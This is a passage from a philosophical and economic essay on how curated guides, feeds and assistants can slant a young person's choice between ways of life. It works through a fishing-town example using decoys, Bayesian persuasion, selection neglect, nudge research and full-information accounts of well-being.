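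The other methods work even when each life gets half the exposure. One is to pick unrepresentative spokespeople. Suppose 200 people have left the town in the past ten years, and 150 are glad they went and 50 regret it. The guide quotes three of the 50. Their accounts are true, but the school leaver cannot tell from them how many others left or how the council chose these three. An agency recruiting for city employers could do the reverse by quoting three people who left and became rich.

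The guide can also start with the drawbacks of one life and the benefits of the other. When it describes leaving, it begins with rents, loneliness and the distance from her family, and mentions wages and courses later. When it describes staying, it begins with her family, the harbour and the house she could afford, and mentions the shortage of work later. A patient reader gets the same facts in either order, but in a conversation the first item often prompts the next question, so she may ask about rents and never hear about the courses.

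A *decoy* is an inferior option that a curator adds to make the favoured one look better. If the school leaver stays, she will earn £22,000 a year and see her family five days a week. If she leaves, she will earn £32,000 and see them once a month. The two are hard to compare, so the council adds a job further along the coast that pays £20,000 and lets her see her family two days a week. This job is worse than staying on both pay and family time, but worse than leaving only on pay. Hardly anyone would take it, but it gives the school leaver a reason to prefer staying, which is now clearly better than one of the other options. The resulting shift towards staying is the *decoy effect*. The added job also raises the effective number, which makes the guide look more varied.

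The decoy effect is best known from choices between products described by a couple of numbers, such as price and quality. It depends on people seeing that the decoy is worse, and they may not see this if the guide describes each life through stories.

Order and defaults influence people who never compare their options carefully. A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The guide could reserve her a place on a local training course, which she keeps unless she cancels, but leave her to find the application forms for colleges elsewhere herself. Staying in their home community is already the default for most people, since leaving takes effort. Order may matter less when people can see all the options, as they could in the catalogue study by Matz and colleagues.

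The guide can also present one life more vividly than the other. It might show her a film about staying, with the faces and voices of people she knows, but only a table of rents and job vacancies for leaving. The table may contain more information, but the film makes it easier for her to picture herself staying.

Every guide has to list one way of life first and choose some wording, and it is debatable whether any presentation is neutral. In the council's guide, unlike an ordinary one, all these choices favour the same way of life.

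### Persuading people who know the policy

Such methods can still work on people who understand them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a persuader can succeed even with people who reason perfectly and know exactly what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report the full result. If the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

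The same numbers apply to the fishing town. Suppose everyone knows that staying suits 30 out of every 100 school leavers, and a school leaver stays if she thinks the chance that it suits her is at least one half. If the council tells them nothing more, they all leave. But suppose the council can use aptitude tests to tell whom staying suits. It announces that it will show an encouraging portrayal of the town to all 30 of these people and to 30 of the other 70. The remaining 40 will see a discouraging one.

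A school leaver who sees the encouraging portrayal can work out her chances with Bayes's rule:

P(staying suits her | encouraging) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so she stays. In total, 60 people stay, but staying suits only 30. Both portrayals can contain only true statements, and everyone understood the policy.

The method works because Bayes's rule constrains only the average belief. Before seeing anything, each person put her chance at 30%. Afterwards, 60 people put it at 50% and 40 put it at zero, which still averages 30%. The council has raised 60 people's beliefs just far enough to change their decision. This required making the other 40 certain that they should go, but the council loses nothing because those 40 would have left anyway.

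If the council had told all 100 school leavers whether staying suited them, all of them would have ended up in the right life. Under its actual policy, 70 do (30 of those who stay and all 40 who leave). But 70 would also have ended up in the right life if the council had told them nothing and everyone had left. The council's information was honest, and each school leaver was right to act on it, but as a group they are no better off for having received it.

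People can limit the effect by demanding stronger evidence. If a school leaver stays only when the chance that staying suits her is at least t, then staying must suit at least a share t of those who see the encouraging portrayal. The council can therefore persuade at most 0.3/t of the school leavers.

| Chance a person requires before staying | Share of unsuited people who see the encouraging portrayal | Stay, out of 100 | Stay although it does not suit them |
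|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/7 | 60 | 30 |
| 3/4 | 1/7 | 40 | 10 |
| 9/10 | 1/21 | 33 | 3 |

The council does not need to know who is suited to staying. It could offer everyone a trial week on the boats in June. If the week goes well for everyone suited to staying and for three sevenths of the others, the result is the same. The school leavers would learn more from a week in February, which gives the council a reason to hold the trial in June. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to sellers' free trials.

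A single film shown to the whole town could not do this, because everyone would see it whether or not staying suited them, so their beliefs would stay at 30%. The method depends on giving different people different evidence, which personalised feeds and assistants can do easily.

The result is also fragile. The people who stay are exactly undecided, so a little evidence from elsewhere can change their minds. Suppose a school leaver has a cousin in the city who is 1.5 times as likely to advise her to leave when staying does not suit her as when it does. If the cousin does advise her to leave, her estimate of the chance that staying suits her falls from 50% to 40%, and she goes. A council that expected such cousins would have to show the encouraging portrayal to fewer of the people whom staying does not suit.

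Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader cannot hide or distort a result once it is known. In their example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the result. The council may face no such law, and it could leave the school leavers to guess its policy.

### The cases people do not see

The council's task becomes much easier if school leavers show *selection neglect*, which means judging from the cases they see as though nobody had selected them. A school leaver who does this takes the encouraging portrayal as a sign that staying suits her, and does not consider that she might have been shown it even if staying didn't suit her. If all 100 school leavers reasoned this way, the council could show them all the portrayal and they would all stay.

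Suppose instead that half of them neglect selection and half reason carefully. If everyone sees the encouraging portrayal, only those who neglect selection stay. If the council applies its three-sevenths policy to everyone, 60% stay. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can show the portrayal to everyone in the first group and apply the policy to the second, and 80% stay. A curator with records of how each person responded to earlier portrayals might be able to do this.

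In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured selection neglect at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it revealed every remaining number over 100, and it added lower ones only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin, so those who guessed "above" could work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average.

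In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two missing numbers as 70 each gives an estimate of 110, which was also the true average. The median guess was 120. A control group saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and its median guess was 110.

Enke scored each guess from 0, for fully allowing for the missing numbers, to 1, for averaging only the visible ones. Over eight tasks, the 74 people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. About half of the participants followed a consistent rule, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or did not correct at all.

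Feedback on six earlier tasks did not help. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers had not come to mind. In further experiments, neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to infer.

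Much like a personalised feed, Enke's computer took a person's first inclination and supplied cases that supported it. A school leaver who mentions that she might like to stay, and then hears from a series of contented fishermen, is in a similar position. Her task is harder in some ways, because nobody has told her the selection rule and she does not know how many people were left out or what they would say. But she can look for them, which Enke's participants could not do, and she has more reason to.

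A curator can also say nothing about a subject. In theory this should not work on a sceptical audience. Suppose newcomers' average happiness in five cities is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and each city can publish its true score or keep quiet. If all five kept quiet, people would assume each scored 3, so the cities with a 4 and a 5 would have a reason to publish. People would then assume that a silent city scored 2, so the city with a 3 would publish too. The assumed score would fall to 1.5, the city with a 2 would publish, and people would know that the only silent city was the worst.

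Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the others' responses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

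Repeated feedback seems to have helped in this game but not in Enke's, perhaps because the tasks or the amount of feedback differed. Either way, a school leaver gets very little practice at deciding whether to leave her home town, because she makes that decision only once or twice in her life.

### Forced choices that feel free

A school leaver might think she would notice if someone were steering her. Psychologists have tested whether people do notice, using magic tricks like the ones Tristan Harris based his warning about menus on.

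*Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a professional magician approached people on university campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. He asked each person to choose a card by looking at it as he flicked through a deck in about half a second, and he let one card stay visible for longer than the rest. Of 105 people, 98% chose that card. When he asked those people whether he had influenced them, 91% said they had felt free to choose any card.

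The researchers asked 61 participants why they had picked the card. About half had no reason. Some said it was the only card they had seen clearly, or that it had stood out. Ten gave explanations unrelated to what had happened. The most common was that the card had a bright colour, and some people said this even about a black card. In experiments on choice blindness, people similarly explain choices they never made.

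The 98% overstates how easily people can be led, because the chosen card was probably the only one that anybody could see clearly. The rest of the deck was shown only briefly, just as the option of leaving is mentioned only briefly when it gets 20 words out of 1,000. The researchers also ran a computer version with 43 students, who watched 26 cards flash past. One card stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students chose the longer one in 30% of trials, well above the 4% or so expected if every card had an equal chance, but far below 98%. Afterwards, 60% said they had noticed that one card appeared for longer. Even those students chose it in 23% of trials, some of them deliberately.

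Subtler cues have a smaller effect. In a study quoted by MindBlog (2020), a performer used hidden cues to suggest the three of diamonds, and 18% of viewers named that card. None of 23 people did after a version without the cues. Most participants did not notice the cues and felt in control of their choice. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes an experiment by Argentine and Spanish researchers in which people felt just as free about forced choices as about real ones.

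People don't mind which card they pick, so we can't infer much from these success rates about how many school leavers the council could persuade to stay. The finding about how free people felt is more relevant, because even people who had almost no choice reported feeling free. A school leaver's sense that she chose freely is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered her.

### The dispute over nudges

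A large literature on *nudges* covers choices that people do care about, such as what to eat or how to save. A nudge is a change in how a choice is set up that steers people without removing any option. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 measured effects. The average was a Cohen's d of 0.43, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If half the school leavers would stay without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 67%.

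Critics replied that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Averaging the published results as if they were all the results is selection neglect, the same mistake Enke's participants made with numbers on a screen. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with several statistical models of publication bias, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data. They did this once with all the effects and once with only the most precise estimate from each study.

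| Type of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as rewording a fact or saying what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults, effort and the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of school leavers who stay from 50% to about 52%, and an effect of 0.11 would raise it to about 54%. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that a second team, Szászi and colleagues, used a different correction and found an average effect of about zero. According to The Conversation's *Nudge theory doesn't work after all, says new evidence review*, some researchers also called for the original paper to be retracted because its data appeared to include studies with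 faked results.

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates their results. Their main analysis is inconclusive about whether nudges as a whole have an effect, and the analysis with the most precise estimates favours an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an effect is clear for information and assistance nudges. It is inconclusive for structure nudges, where the plausible effect ranges from zero to almost 0.5, and the upper end is larger than the original average.

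Data Colada objected to averaging the effects at all because the studies tested very different things. An average of the effects of a new default and a reworded leaflet doesn't describe either one. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that such differences are an important issue. Their own analysis had found signs that effects vary in every type of nudge and every subject area except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

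Later work that corrects for missing studies has also found little effect. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) came to that conclusion about attempts to change people's behaviour without paying them. František Bartoš is an author of both this paper and the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, so the two are not entirely independent.

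These results suggest that the fishing town's council would gain little from rewording its facts about leaving. It might gain more from the reserved place on the training course or the job along the coast. But a group average can hide what a personalised guide could do. Suppose a film about the harbour makes half of the school leavers keener to stay and the other half keener to leave by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, but a council that knew how each school leaver would react could show the film only to the first half.

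### From small choices to whole lives

Most nudge studies concern decisions that people make quickly and seldom think about again. A school leaver may think for years about leaving. She can visit the city, talk to people who have moved there, and change her mind after using the guide. She also cares far more about where she lives than about which card she picks. The council's methods should therefore be weaker here, and a decoy that sways people choosing a camera may have no effect on a choice between family and a career.

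In Enke's study, people who took more time neglected selection less, but the link was weak. If the link was causal, someone who ignored the missing numbers would have needed about four more minutes per task to correct for them fully, when the average task took 48 seconds. Harder tasks took people longer and still produced more neglect. Comparing two lives is much harder than averaging six numbers, so people may spend the extra time weighing rents against wages without ever thinking of the missing people.

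Small effects can also add up if a way of life results from many small choices. Suppose a young person makes 101 choices about courses, friends and weekend jobs, each of which ties her slightly more to the town or to somewhere else, and she ends up living wherever most of them tie her. Without any steering, she has a 50% chance of staying. If the guide raises the chance that each choice ties her to the town from 50% to 52%, her chance of staying rises to about 66%, assuming the choices are independent and equally important. Much of this effect disappears if she notices after thirty choices that she is becoming more tied to the town than she wants and corrects course, but she will not notice if she is drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense.

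Time for reflection helps most when it brings new evidence. The school leavers in the persuasion model already reason perfectly, so more thought would not change their conclusions, and 60 of them would still stay. Someone whose only information comes from the council's guide could think about it for ten years without becoming better able to judge, but a month in the city might teach them enough to decide.

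## Whether a way of life can be presented neutrally

A school leaver who complains that the council's guide was slanted seems to be comparing it with an unslanted one. If no unslanted guide could exist, her complaint needs another basis. Philosophers have tried to describe something close to an unslanted guide because a popular theory of what is good for a person depends on one.

### What a fully informed person would want

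People sometimes want things that would be bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. So if a person's good depends on her desires, it presumably depends on the desires she would have if she knew what she was getting. On a *full-information account*, a life is good for a person if she would want it once she knew all the relevant facts about it and its alternatives. Sobel traces the idea to Mill's judges.

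Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), uses a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which of her desires remain. Brandt wanted the facts alone to change her desires, without praise, rewards or pressure from people she admires. A guide that achieved this would be about as neutral as anyone could reasonably expect.

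Peter Railton proposed another version in 1986. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) describes it using a person, A, and an idealised version of her, A+. If A is the school leaver, A+ is the same young woman with perfect reasoning and complete knowledge of the world, her own character and every life open to her. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for herself. For example, A+ knows every street in the city and needs no map, but she would want A to carry one.

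This yields a neutral verdict only if there is a correct way to present the facts, one person can appreciate all the lives, and her verdict doesn't depend on how she came to know them. The school leaver also needs a reason to care what A+ thinks. Critics have attacked each of these assumptions.

### The same facts in a film and a chart

In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) argued that the same facts can be vividly represented in several ways that affect desire differently, and that none of these ways is uniquely correct. The council's guide could portray fishing with a film of one freezing morning on deck, or with a chart of the income from forty years of work. The film might make the school leaver want to leave, because it helps her imagine the cold. She might want to stay after studying the chart, which helps her imagine never worrying about the rent.

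The council could show her both, but it would still have to decide how long the film runs and which comes last. Asking for the most vivid portrayal doesn't help either, because the film and the chart make different things vivid.

Velleman also pointed out that nobody can know everything. A person who did would need a different mind, and he wrote, in a passage Campbell quotes, that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". One version of the school leaver might have an enormous memory for statistics, and another might have extraordinary sympathy. The two could know the same facts and still want different things. A philosopher who prefers one version because its answers seem sensible is relying on a prior judgment about which answers are sensible.

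Don Loeb raised a similar problem in 1995. According to Campbell, Loeb objected that repeatedly going over the same information can make a person bored, bitter or indifferent. The school leaver might come to love the harbour after ten films about it and be sick of it after thirty. Brandt's procedure requires repetition, but the facts don't determine how much is enough.

Sobel partly answers the charge that any choice among presentations is arbitrary. He thinks the purpose of informing a person is to give her an accurate idea of what each option would be like for her, including how it would feel. This rules out a guide that never mentions the cold, but it doesn't settle how to choose between two portrayals that each accurately describe a different part of the life.

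### Three lives in two orders

Perhaps the school leaver would not need portrayals if she could live each life herself. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995) both considered an idealised person who does this and concluded that it would not work.

If someone lives several lives in turn and remembers the earlier ones, those memories change her experience of the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot experience another the way a person who had never been kissed would. Campbell imagines a man whose possible lives all include 1963. He would feel the full shock of President Kennedy's assassination only in the first life he lived.

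Such effects can reverse a person's judgment of which life is better. Imagine that the school leaver tries an office job in the city, work on her aunt's boat, and life in a convent, each for long enough to know it well, and rates each out of 10. If she came to each fresh, she would give the city 7, the boat 5 and the convent 7. But she learns to love bustle in the city and silence in the convent, so whichever of the two she tries first lowers her rating of the other by 4 points. Trying the boat doesn't affect her other ratings, and the order doesn't affect her rating of the boat.

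| Life | City, boat, convent | Convent, boat, city | Memory wiped between lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Boat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Convent | 3 | 7 | 7 |

If she tries the lives in the first order, she ranks the city highest and the convent lowest. If she tries them in the second, she ranks the convent highest and the city lowest. In both cases she has tried all three lives and nobody has deceived her. If she spent equal time on each, the effective number is 3 both times. A curator who knew how the lives would change her could produce either ranking just by choosing the order.

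To handle a similar problem, Sobel says, a careful test of ice cream would have people cleanse their palates between flavours and would vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour. Averaging the school leaver's ratings over all six possible orders gives each life a 5, although she did not rate the three lives equally in any order.

Averaging can remove the effect of toothpaste on how ice cream tastes, because the toothpaste has nothing to do with the flavour. But a love of silence is part of what a convent gives the people who live there, so it is hard to say whether it distorts or improves a woman's view of the city after she has lived in one. Choosing a way of life often changes a person's tastes, whereas eating licorice ice cream instead of peach does not, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper.

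Suppose a school leaver tries several lives and rates each one. Wiping her memory between lives removes the effect of order, but then somebody has to compare the ratings. Two lives can both get a 7 without being equally good, because she rates the city as a woman who has come to love bustle and the convent as a woman who has come to love silence. If she gets all her memories back at the end, she will judge the lives by whatever tastes she has at that moment.

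Rosati's example, as Norlin recounts it, is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first fully and obtuse to appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks the example shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

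Sobel raised a further difficulty, which Campbell calls the problem of "too many voices". Someone has to decide whether to inform the school leaver as she is at 18 or as she will be at 50. Asking her in old age doesn't settle this, because she would become a different old woman in each life she might lead.

### Whether she should listen

Even if A+ could reach a verdict, the school leaver might not care about it. In one of Rosati's examples, a person freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and so might want her to be more tactful. If she lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself wants it.

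Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, the adviser's opinion connects with something she already cares about, but this doesn't help if she has no such wish. Sobel gives an everyday reason to think the gap is usually smaller. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and the desires they form from the answers don't feel alien to them.

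An adviser also has to convey what it knows. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what information that self could reliably convey. A+ may know exactly what the convent is like, but the school leaver has never lived in one. A+ would have to describe it to her in words or pictures, and would face Velleman's problem in choosing them.

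### What survives the objections

How serious the objections are depends on what the informed verdict is for. Sobel discusses David Enoch's 2005 comparison between improving a person's knowledge and repairing a watch. People repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, they would have no reason to repair it. Enoch concluded that anyone who thinks desires make a life good has no obvious reason to improve those desires first. Sobel replies that what each life would be like is an independent fact to get right.

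If a person reaches opposite verdicts on two lives depending on the order in which she learns about them, that is a serious problem for the view that her informed verdict makes a life good, since the same life would then be both better and worse for her than the other. It is a smaller problem for someone who treats the verdict as evidence of which life is better. Evidence that is sometimes distorted by order can still be useful, though not when the difference between the lives is smaller than the distortion.

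Campbell argues that a rough ranking is enough. In his version, the informed person compares possible lives two at a time, as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each win, one for each tie and none for each loss. Suppose she can't decide between X and Y or between Y and Z, but is sure that X beats Z. X then gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1, so the ranking reflects small differences she couldn't detect directly. Campbell concedes that nobody can feel a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. But people compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully taste both at once.

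This reply works partly because Campbell changes the question to how satisfying each life feels from the inside. He expects different informed judges to rank lives the same way because the satisfaction is already part of each experience. But he admits that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that she would not want that life for herself even if she knew how satisfying it would be. So an accurate ranking of satisfaction would not settle which life she should choose.

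Alternatively, some lives may be incomparable. If the city and the convent swap places in the school leaver's ranking whenever she tries them in a different order, perhaps neither is better for her. She could still make a partial ranking. She might rate a fourth life, working off a debt in a locked factory, at 1 whatever she had tried before. The factory would then always come last, and she could fairly criticise a guide that recommended it, even if she had never seen a perfectly neutral guide.

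Norlin suggests requiring less information, so that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Rosati writes of ordinary conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions are much more realistic, but a curator can influence which information is available. If "available" covers only what the council's guide contains, the council can pass the test by leaving things out. The standard works better if "available" includes whatever a person could find with reasonable effort, such as the website of the cooperative farm that the nurse never heard about.

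Some philosophers explain what makes a life good without appealing to an informed person. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* defends the view that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies a person's actual desires, including ill-informed ones. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that what matters is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and that her preferences between two lives do not determine which is better for her. If so, it doesn't matter that a nun would dislike the city. But a school leaver who has led neither life still has to predict how she would feel in each, and her predictions depend on how others portray those lives.

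Sobel's own position reflects how unsettled the debate is. In 1994 he called the full-information approach "unworkable", but in 2009 he still thought accounts based on informed desires were the most plausible available.

### Every guide has to start somewhere

The lack of a neutral guide can also serve as an excuse. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. Their example is the director of a school cafeteria who has learned that children take more of whatever is at eye level. She has to put something there, whether she arranges the food for the children's health, for profit or at random. She can't give the children what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the arrangement.

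*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that there is no neutral point between left and right, since moderate views are also a political position. Taking no position doesn't help, because it favours the stronger side. If the council's guide refused to discuss either staying or leaving, the school leaver would have only the town she sees every day to go on.

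Even if no presentation is completely neutral, it doesn't follow that all are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The guide could randomly choose which life to list first for each reader. The order might still influence every reader, but it would not push the whole year group in the same direction. The argument from unavoidability also applies only to features that a guide cannot do without, such as an order, and not to optional ones, such as a decoy job along the coast.

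Admitting a bias is another way to reduce its effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that an AI system could label a one-sided answer as one-sided, but warn that the label does not remove the harm the content may do. A council could print on its guide that it wants people to stay. This would probably not be enough, since in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, the persuader succeeds even with people who know what the persuader wants.

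### Verdicts that survive a change of presentation

One way to judge a guide without a neutral version for comparison is to vary it and see whether readers' verdicts change. Half of the school leavers could read about staying first and half about leaving. The guide could say either how many of those who left are still away after five years or how many have returned, and the case for leaving could come from someone who left or from someone who stayed. If a verdict stays the same across all these versions, none of the differences between them produced it. In the example of the three lives, the boat's rating stays the same, but the ratings of the city and the convent change.

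The test has eight versions, which combine two orders, two frames and two advocates. A single person can't take it properly because she would read the second version with the first in mind. Researchers can give the versions to different people, but then they learn about the group rather than any one person.

A verdict can also stay the same across versions for a bad reason. A girl who has heard all her life that the sea is no place for women may reject the boat in all eight. All eight might also leave out the cooperative farm, and reordering the other lives would not reveal the omission. Sometimes a verdict changes although nothing is wrong, because two lives suit a person almost equally well and any small difference can change which one they choose.

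### Portrayals that both sides accept

A guide could instead be required to satisfy the people it describes. Those who stayed in the town would have to accept its portrayal of staying, and those who left, its portrayal of leaving. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related standard for political answers by AI models. The paper calls an answer neutral if two opposing sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

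The study used 200 questions from Reddit posts, covering 20 issues on which Americans disagree, such as abortion and gun control. Five AI models gave their usual answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer in favour of each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. In total, 7,434 people gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1. For the statement "I approve of this AI response", a neutral rating counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75.

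| Answer by GPT-5.4 | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of the balanced answer almost as much as they approved of one that took their own side. Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. So people on opposite sides of an issue can often accept the same description of their disagreement. Their approval was lukewarm, though, since a score of 0.68 falls short of "agree".

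The standard fails when one side objects to any mention of the other. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their side. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Parents who think nobody should leave the town would reject any guide that described leaving, however accurately, so a council that needed their approval could not mention leaving.

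People may also approve of a portrayal of their own way of life because it flatters them. Members of a closed religious community might accept a film that leaves out everyone who left in distress. Former members would reject that film, but current members might see a film that former members accepted as an attack. Stray and colleagues assume two sides in their tests, although their definition allows for more, and a way of life can have many, including members, former members, their children, and people who wanted to join and could not. Even a portrayal that all of them approved of could be inaccurate if they shared the same mistake.

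### Equal effort for each life

A council could also give each life the same number of words, the same film budget, and advocates of similar skill who want to win. This is easy to check, and it would have prevented several of the methods described earlier, such as setting a film about staying against a table of rents. Nobody would have to know what a neutral portrayal looks like or approve of the result.

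Presenting two ways of life with equal effort can mislead people when the evidence favors one of them. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make a less credible one look just as valid. If 95 out of 100 people who join a sales scheme lose their savings, a skilled advocate with a good film could still make joining look like a reasonable alternative to nursing. To avoid this, the guide would need to give the 95 more weight than the other five, which would mean treating the two sides differently.

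Equal time can also be too little for an unfamiliar way of life. The school leaver has spent eighteen years in the town and knows its streets, its jokes and most of its people. Ten minutes of film about the town and ten about the city would still leave her knowing far more about the town. To make up for this, the council would have to give the city more time, and someone would have to decide how much.

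## When approval of one's own way of life is manufactured

Suppose the school leaver reads the council's guide, stays in the fishing town, and says at thirty-five that she is glad she did. The guide shaped her opinion of the lives she turned down, so it may have helped to produce her approval of the life she chose, which her neighbours may take as a sign that the guide served her well.

*Endorsement* is a person's considered approval of the way of life she leads. An endorsement is *manufactured* if it results from how somebody or something selected and presented the alternatives, and if she would have come to approve of her life whether or not it was good for her. A slanted guide does not always manufacture endorsement. If it steered her toward a job she loves, but she would have left within a year if she had hated it, her endorsement still depends on how well the life suits her.

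### Sour grapes, teaching and threats

Manufactured endorsement is easy to confuse with *adaptive preference*, which the philosopher Jon Elster described in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A preference is adaptive if it has changed in this way to fit what a person can get. The person is unaware of the change, which LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A preface to Elster's book contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who may rationally train themselves to want what the world offers.

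Adaptive preferences come from limits on the ways of life available to a person, while manufactured endorsements come from limits on the ones she encounters. A girl who can't afford college and decides that city people are shallow has an adaptive preference, and a grant might change her mind. A girl who could afford it but has heard only from people who regretted leaving may have a manufactured endorsement of the town. A grant wouldn't change her mind, but a weekend with a cousin in the city might. A curator can also cause adaptive preferences by making an available option look unavailable. If the guide gives the impression that colleges rarely accept people from the town, some readers will decide that they never wanted to go.

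Education also changes what people approve of, but good education makes them better at telling which lives suit them. If a school takes its pupils out on fishing boats in February, more of those who would thrive at sea will choose fishing, and fewer of the others will. Lessons that made both groups equally keen to fish would have the same effect as a slanted guide, even if a qualified teacher gave them.

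An honest persuader offers reasons he believes and would withdraw them if they turned out to be false. A fisherman may urge the school leaver to stay because the work is steady. If he would stop saying so once the fleet began laying people off, her decision depends, through him, on whether the work really is steady, and she can also check that herself.

Coercion changes what people do. If the council threatened to evict her parents, she might stay and resent it every day. Her staying would not be evidence of whether the life was good, but her complaints still would be, because the threat would not have changed her opinion.

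### How much approval proves

A person's approval of her life is evidence that it is good only if she would be less likely to approve of a bad one. To notice that her life is bad, she often has to compare it with others, and she can compare it only with lives she has encountered. If a curator chose and framed those lives to keep her watching, for example, or to keep workers from leaving her town, she may approve of her life whether it is good or bad, and an observer learns little from her approval.

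Bayes's rule shows how much is lost. Suppose that a life is as likely to be good as bad for the person leading it, and that under ordinary conditions 90% of people with a good life approve of it and 30% of people with a bad one do. Then

P(good | approves) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Her approval raises the chance that her life is good from 50% to 75%. If curation increases the two approval rates to 95% and 90%, the result is

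P(good | approves) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

| Approve of a good life | Approve of a bad life | Chance the life is good if she approves | Chance the life is good if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Overall approval rises from 60% in the first row to 92.5% in the third. A curator could call that a success, although each person's approval is now almost no evidence that her life is good. Disapproval remains useful evidence for longer. In the third row, one person's approval raises the chance that her life is good by about one percentage point, while one person's disapproval lowers it by 17. Both become worthless as evidence only in the last row, where the endorsement is fully manufactured.

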